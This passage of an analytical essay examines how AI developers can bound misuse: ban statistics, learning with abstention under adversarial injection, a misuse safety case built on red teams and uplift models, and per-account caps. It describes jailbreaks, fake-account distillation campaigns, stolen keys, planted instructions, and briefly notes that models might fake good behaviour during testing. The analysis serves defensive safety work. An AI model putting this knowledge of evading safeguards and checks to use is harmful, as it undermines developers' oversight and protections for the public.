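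Some bans are also mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or 0.4% of the total, but only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. If all bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million would be mistakes. The real number could be lower, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, or higher, if many wrongly banned people opened another account instead of appealing.

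Users who open many accounts inflate the ban count further. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude*, Anthropic attributed more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three companies. A script that opens thousands of accounts, each banned before it sends a message, would add thousands of bans but no adversarial messages.

The count can also be far too low. It leaves out attackers whom Anthropic hasn't noticed and those who use other people's accounts, and it gives a heavy user the same weight as someone who sent one message. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in the Alibaba distillation campaign between May and July 2026, from about 3,500 accounts, or about 43,000 exchanges per account. Ten messages from each of the 11.4 million banned accounts would total 114 million,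 fewer than those 3,500 accounts produced.

Trends are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Attacks may have become more common, but the company may also have gained users, improved its detectors or enforced its regional rules more strictly.

Its child safety figures show how new detection methods can affect a count. Reports to the US clearing house for such material rose from 421 in the second half of 2024 to 15,079 in the first half of 2026. Of the latest reports, 2,018 came from a classifier for images that aren't in any database of known material. The first two updates mention only matching against known material, so some of the increase reflects better detection.

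Anthropic could support a lower limit on ε by publishing the share of messages that came from accounts it banned for trying to defeat safeguards, after allowing for mistaken bans and for those accounts' harmless messages. An upper limit would also require a random audit of the accounts it has never banned.

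## Guarantees that do not need the fraction

A developer who can't find a trustworthy upper limit on ε can still make guarantees that don't depend on it. The system can decline difficult cases, or the developer can estimate how much effort misuse would take or cap how much each account sends. Each approach replaces the limit on ε with other assumptions, some of which are just as hard to check.

### Declining to answer

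Goel and colleagues study a learner that may decline to answer. Before it starts, an adversary picks the benign distribution B and a true rule, which gives each case the answer yes or no. The rule must come from a class fixed in advance, such as all the possible cut-offs in the earlier guessing game. Each round then has four steps:

1. The adversary decides whether to inject a case.
2. If it does, it may choose any case at all. Otherwise, nature draws one from B.
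3. The learner sees the case, but not where it came from, and answers yes or no or declines.
4. The learner finds out the true answer.

The learner makes an error when it answers any case wrongly or refuses to answer a benign one. Refusing an injected case does not count as an error, though the learner never finds out which of its refusals were exempt. If these refusals counted, the adversary in the guessing game could keep forcing errors whether the learner guessed or refused, and the total would grow with the number of injected cases. The rule also makes practical sense, because a refusal harms an ordinary user but not an attacker.

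In the guessing game, the learner can avoid all mistakes by answering only when every cut-off that fits the past answers agrees. It declines when a number falls in the gap between the highest number known to be below the cut-off and the lowest known to be above it. The nth benign number can land in that gap only if it is the closest benign number so far on its side of the cut-off. At most two of the first n benign numbers can be the closest on their side, so the chance that the learner declines the nth is at most 2/n. Injected numbers come with true answers and can only narrow the gap. Adding up 2/n over 10 million rounds gives an expected total of at most about 33 benign refusals, regardless of how many numbers the adversary injects.

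This cautious strategy fails for more complicated rules. Suppose the answer is yes inside either of two intervals, and benign numbers almost never fall in one of them. Until an example from that interval appears, almost any new number might lie in it, so a learner that answered only when certain would decline nearly everything. The learner has to risk some mistakes and learn from them.

The number of mistakes depends on how flexible the class of rules is. The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. For cut-offs, d is 1, because a cut-off can be placed on either side of any single number, but no cut-off has 0.3 above it and 0.6 below it. For single intervals, d is 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three numbers without the middle one.

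Goel and colleagues' learner keeps track of the rules that fit the answers so far and measures their disagreement as the probability that they could still give k fresh benign cases every possible combination of labels, where k starts at d and drops as the learner makes progress. For a new case, the learner calculates how much disagreement would remain after a yes and after a no. If both would leave at least 60% of the current disagreement, it declines to answer. Otherwise it gives the answer that would leave more. When that answer is wrong, the true one removes more than 40% of the disagreement, so the learner can make only a limited number of mistakes before almost no disagreement is left. An adversary can inject any number of cases, but none can bring back a rule the learner has ruled out.

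If T now stands for the number of cases, the learner makes, on average, at most about d² log T mistakes and 6d benign refusals. With d = 10 and T = 10 million, that is about 1,600 mistakes and 60 refusals. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reduces the limit on mistakes to a multiple of d log T, as Goel and colleagues had conjectured was possible. The older method sets a new budget of mistakes each time k drops, while the newer one needs only one budget because it combines all values of k in a single weighted total. In the same example, the newer method makes at most 560 mistakes and, on average, at most two benign refusals. Both limits stay the same whether ε is 1 in 1,000 or 99 in 100.

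### When the benign distribution is unknown

These figures assume that the learner knows B exactly. Edelman and Goel call this a very strong form of access, because the learner can look up the exact value of any quantity that depends on B. Estimating those quantities in the obvious way would take a number of samples that grows like T raised to some multiple of d. For d = 10 and T = 10 million, T^d is 10^70.

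Edelman and Goel's proof that errors can grow like √T without this knowledge uses a stream in which benign and injected cases look the same. For 10 million cases, the stream has about 3,200 blocks of 3,200 cases each. Every block draws from its own set of about 3,200 possible inputs, only one of which has the answer yes. One randomly chosen block is benign and the adversary injected the rest, but the data don't show which block is benign. If the learner declines a case, the chance that the case was benign is 1 in 3,200. If it answers no before the yes has appeared, its chance of being wrong is about the same. Either way, these small risks add up over 10 million cases.

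Only 1 case in 3,200 is benign in this construction, so the construction doesn't rule out much better results on a service where most users are benign. A developer who knew that ε was small might be able to use that fact.

A learner that doesn't know B can make fewer mistakes by refusing more benign cases. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) proves that, even for some classes with d = 1, an adversary can force at least T^α/32 mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 benign refusals, for any α from 0 to 1. So a learner that guarantees at most one expected mistake in 10 million cases may have to refuse about 156,000 benign ones.

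Yu and Blanchard also give the first method that works for every class with a finite VC dimension without knowing B. When it balances the two kinds of error, both grow roughly like T^(3/4), or about 180,000 in 10 million cases, ignoring constants and d. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues reduce this to √(dT), which is 10,000 for d = 10, and prove that no method can achieve slower growth for every class. With constants included, their upper bound on mistakes for these values is about 69,000, while the lower bound on total errors is only about 10.

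The √(dT) result also assumes an oblivious adversary. Against an adaptive adversary, the results in both papers require the class of rules to have additional structure, which linear classifiers have. Yu and Blanchard leave open whether a similar result holds for every class with a finite VC dimension. This gap is serious for a live service because its attackers can adapt.

### Why the result doesn't carry over to a chat model

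Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues give an example from computing in which the assumptions are realistic. A processor can guess which way a program will branch and start work early, or it can wait. It finds out which way was right soon afterwards, when the program reaches the branch. A wrong guess wastes some computation, and the processor can learn from it.

A request to a chat assistant has no single right reply, but a filter in front of the assistant might have a yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether the request is forbidden. To apply the theorem, the developer would need a class of rules that certainly contains the true one and has a small enough VC dimension, d. With 10 million cases, even the improved bound guarantees nothing once d is above about 180,000, because it then exceeds 10 million mistakes. If careful reviewers disagree about the same request, there may not be a true rule.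 Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques rely strongly on error-free labels.

Feedback is another problem. Both papers show that the learner does not need the true answer after it declines, but it must still find out about every mistake. An attacker who gets a forbidden answer has no reason to report it, so reviewers would have to check every request the filter lets through. The learner must also correct itself before the next case arrives. If the filter wrongly lets through a jailbreak and the developer updates it once a day, a thousand people can paste the same text before the correction, causing a thousand failures that the theorem would count as one mistake.

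### Modelling attackers' effort

Another approach is to estimate how much work misuse would take and how many people would do that work. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that an assistant adds little expected harm. A safety case is a structured argument in which evidence supports narrow claims, and those claims support a broad one. The attackers in this example are novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

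The developer draws up a list of harmful requests that such a person would need answered. Members of a paid red team try to get those answers, in any order and any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as one from the same model without safeguards. Each member's results form a curve of requests fulfilled over time. If a member finds a universal jailbreak after 40 hours, their curve stays flat until then and rises steeply afterward.

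Account bans would keep interrupting the red team's search, so instead of banning members, the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A separate team determines how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks that banned users would face.

An uplift model then converts hours into harm. Let M be the expected number of misuse attempts a year, H the expected damage from a successful attempt, and p(t) the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t. Then

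yearly risk = M × H × (average of p(t)),

where the average is over the willingness-to-pay distribution, which describes how long attackers will keep trying. The developer calculates this risk for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the uplift.

Experts estimate p(t) for attackers with no assistant and for those with an unprotected one. The red team's curves give the version with safeguards. If an attacker makes Q requests per unit of time and needs an extra time E(r) to get r requests past the safeguards, then

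p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

So if the unprotected assistant would bring someone to a certain point in one month, and evading the safeguards takes another month, the same person gets there in two. (The paper's formula for the risk without an assistant contains the unprotected curve, apparently by mistake, since its definitions call for the no-assistant curve.)

In a made-up example, there are 100 attempts a year. Ninety people give up after two months and ten after a year, and safeguards double the time everything takes.

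| | Chance of success in 2 months | Chance of success in 12 months | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.011 |
| Unprotected assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 0.19 |
| Safeguarded assistant | 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.049 |

The safeguarded assistant adds about 0.038 successes a year, or one every 26 years. If each causes $1 billion of damage, the uplift is about $38 million a year. Extra benign traffic wouldn't change this result, but it doesn't limit the failure rate. A jailbreak that saves attackers no time adds nothing to the uplift, even if it makes the assistant break its rules thousands of times a day.

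### Responding before the harm occurs

Safeguards can weaken after release, so the developer that Clymer and colleagues describe follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below a threshold. After release, the red team keeps searching for weaknesses, including on social media and black markets. If the forecast risk rises above the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

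A month may be enough because the attempts in the model take a long time. In the paper's example simulation, the annualized risk crosses the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. A month would be far too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause the same harm in a few days. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem.

The simulation also assumes that publishing a jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts. That seems optimistic, since a working jailbreak tends to attract attackers. In the made-up example, losing all the safeguards would eventually raise the uplift from 0.038 to about 0.18 successes a year. If attempts also tripled, it would reach about 0.56, almost 15 times the original figure.

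### The weakest premises of the safety case

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". For example, they assume that attempts are independent, that attackers make the same requests with or without safeguards, and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. They list "expert assessment" as the evidence that these assumptions are conservative, and also as the evidence for the model's parameters and for the claim that the harmful requests are representative.

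Experts have little data for estimating M or the chance of success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that evaluators can consult records of past cyberattacks but have no similar database for biology. Biosecurity experts must therefore reason about attacks that have never happened.

Even with records, some estimates are unreliable. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a Delphi study (a structured survey of experts) on how much AI would help with a ransomware attack. One expert seems to have ignored the starting value they were supposed to adjust and gave a figure three times lower. Another gave the same estimate for every benchmark task linked to a risk factor, although harder tasks should generally have implied more help from the AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a four-step procedure meant to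 reduce overconfidence, but the numbers still come from experts' judgement.

The uplift is proportional to M, so an error in M produces an equal proportional error in the uplift. If there are 1,000 attempts a year instead of 100, the uplift is ten times as large. The uplift also depends on how many people persist. In the example, the ten people who keep going for a year account for about four-fifths of the risk with safeguards. If there were 20 such people among the 100, the uplift would be about 75% higher.

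The red team also has to be at least as good at evading safeguards as the attackers. The safety case requires red team members to be more competent on average than individual novices and to have at least equal resources. Members get bonuses for success and own no shares in the company, since shareholders might prefer the release to go ahead. But after release, a far larger group of people can search for jailbreaks and share them. The red team may find the ones they post, but not the ones they share privately. The safety case also does not cover an organized group with more than $30,000.

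A final premise is that the model behaves the same way in the evaluation as in deployment. Part of the evidence is a 2025 judgement that language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. A developer would have to justify that judgement again for each new model. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", though they think an uncertain model is generally better than none.

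### Limits on access

A developer can also limit how much attackers are able to send. Suppose attackers control K accounts, and each account can start at most c conversations a day. They can then start at most Kc conversations a day between them. With N benign conversations a day,

expected failures a day ≤ bN + sKc.

If each account is capped at 20 conversations a day, 1,000 adversarial accounts can have at most 20,000 conversations a day. If s is 0.01, these cause at most 200 expected failures. Benign users add about 10 if they have 10 million conversations and b is 1 in 1,000,000.

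The same reasoning gives an upper limit on ε. If the service has 10 million conversations, at most 20,000 of them, or 1 in 500, can be adversarial. The developer needs an upper limit on K to calculate this, but doesn't need to recognize attacks, as an estimate from a detector would require.

Caps are most useful when a few accounts send most of the attacks. In the earlier example, one adversarial account sent 490,010 of the 500,000 adversarial messages. A cap of 100 messages per account would have cut the adversarial total to about 10,000 without affecting the honest customers, who sent 10 each.

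A cap slows a patient attacker but doesn't stop one. If each conversation has an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker limited to 20 conversations a day has a 2% chance of succeeding each day and a more than 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in a year. The delay helps only if the developer uses the time to ban the account or fix the weakness.

### Bought and stolen accounts

Attackers can respond to a per-account cap by getting more accounts. According to VentureBeat, the distillation campaigns that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax produced more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fake accounts, or roughly 670 per account. With a lifetime cap of 100 exchanges per account, the same campaigns would have needed about 160,000 accounts. That would have been more expensive, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes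 commercial resellers that already run large networks of fraudulent accounts. They spread their traffic over Anthropic's own API and other companies' cloud platforms, so a cap that each platform enforces separately would miss part of it.

Existing accounts can also switch targets quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Stricter checks on new customers at launch would have had little effect on accounts that were already open.

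Developers can respond by applying one cap to a group of linked accounts. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata, and signs of shared infrastructure to trace the campaigns to particular companies. But a group cap works only after the developer has found the links, and attackers will try to hide them.

Stolen keys are harder to deal with, because the thief gets the victim's cap. A large company may need a million conversations a day, which equals the combined cap of 50,000 personal accounts at 20 each. When caps differ, the bound has to use the sum of the caps on all the accounts attackers control, and a single business account can make up most of that sum. Identity checks at sign-up don't help, since the customer who signed up was genuine.

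Planted instructions bypass the limit because they arrive through honest users' accounts. The developer would have to leave these cases out of the bound or limit them separately, for example by restricting what the assistant can do after it reads an untrusted page.

For attackers who need accounts, the developer can at least state what K depends on. If an account costs $20 and attackers can spend $100,000 in total, K is at most 5,000. With a cap of 20 conversations per account per day, that allows at most 100,000 conversations a day. The developer can check the price by trying to get accounts past its own identity checks, much as Clymer and colleagues' separate red team does, and by watching what resellers charge, but the attackers' budget is still an assumption. Stolen accounts may also cost the thief almost nothing, so a price-based limit applies only to accounts that attackers buy or open.

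The table compares these three guarantees with the mixed guarantee, (1 − ε)b + εs.

| Guarantee | What it assumes | What it promises | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed guarantee | Upper limits on b, ε and s | A limit on the failure rate across all users | Attackers become more common than the assumed ε |
| Declining to answer | A true rule from a class with small d, and prompt feedback after every mistake; the strongest bounds also need B | Few mistakes and few benign refusals, however many cases an adversary injects | The right answer is disputed, or mistakes go unnoticed |
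| Misuse safety case | Sound expert estimates of attempts, persistence and damage, and a red team at least as capable as the attackers | A limit on the expected harm that the assistant adds through one kind of misuse | Experts misjudge the attackers, or harm happens faster than the developer can respond |
| Access limits | Upper limits on b, s and the number of adversarial accounts, and caps that the developer can enforce | A limit on the expected number of failures a day | Attackers get more accounts than assumed, or reach the assistant through honest users |
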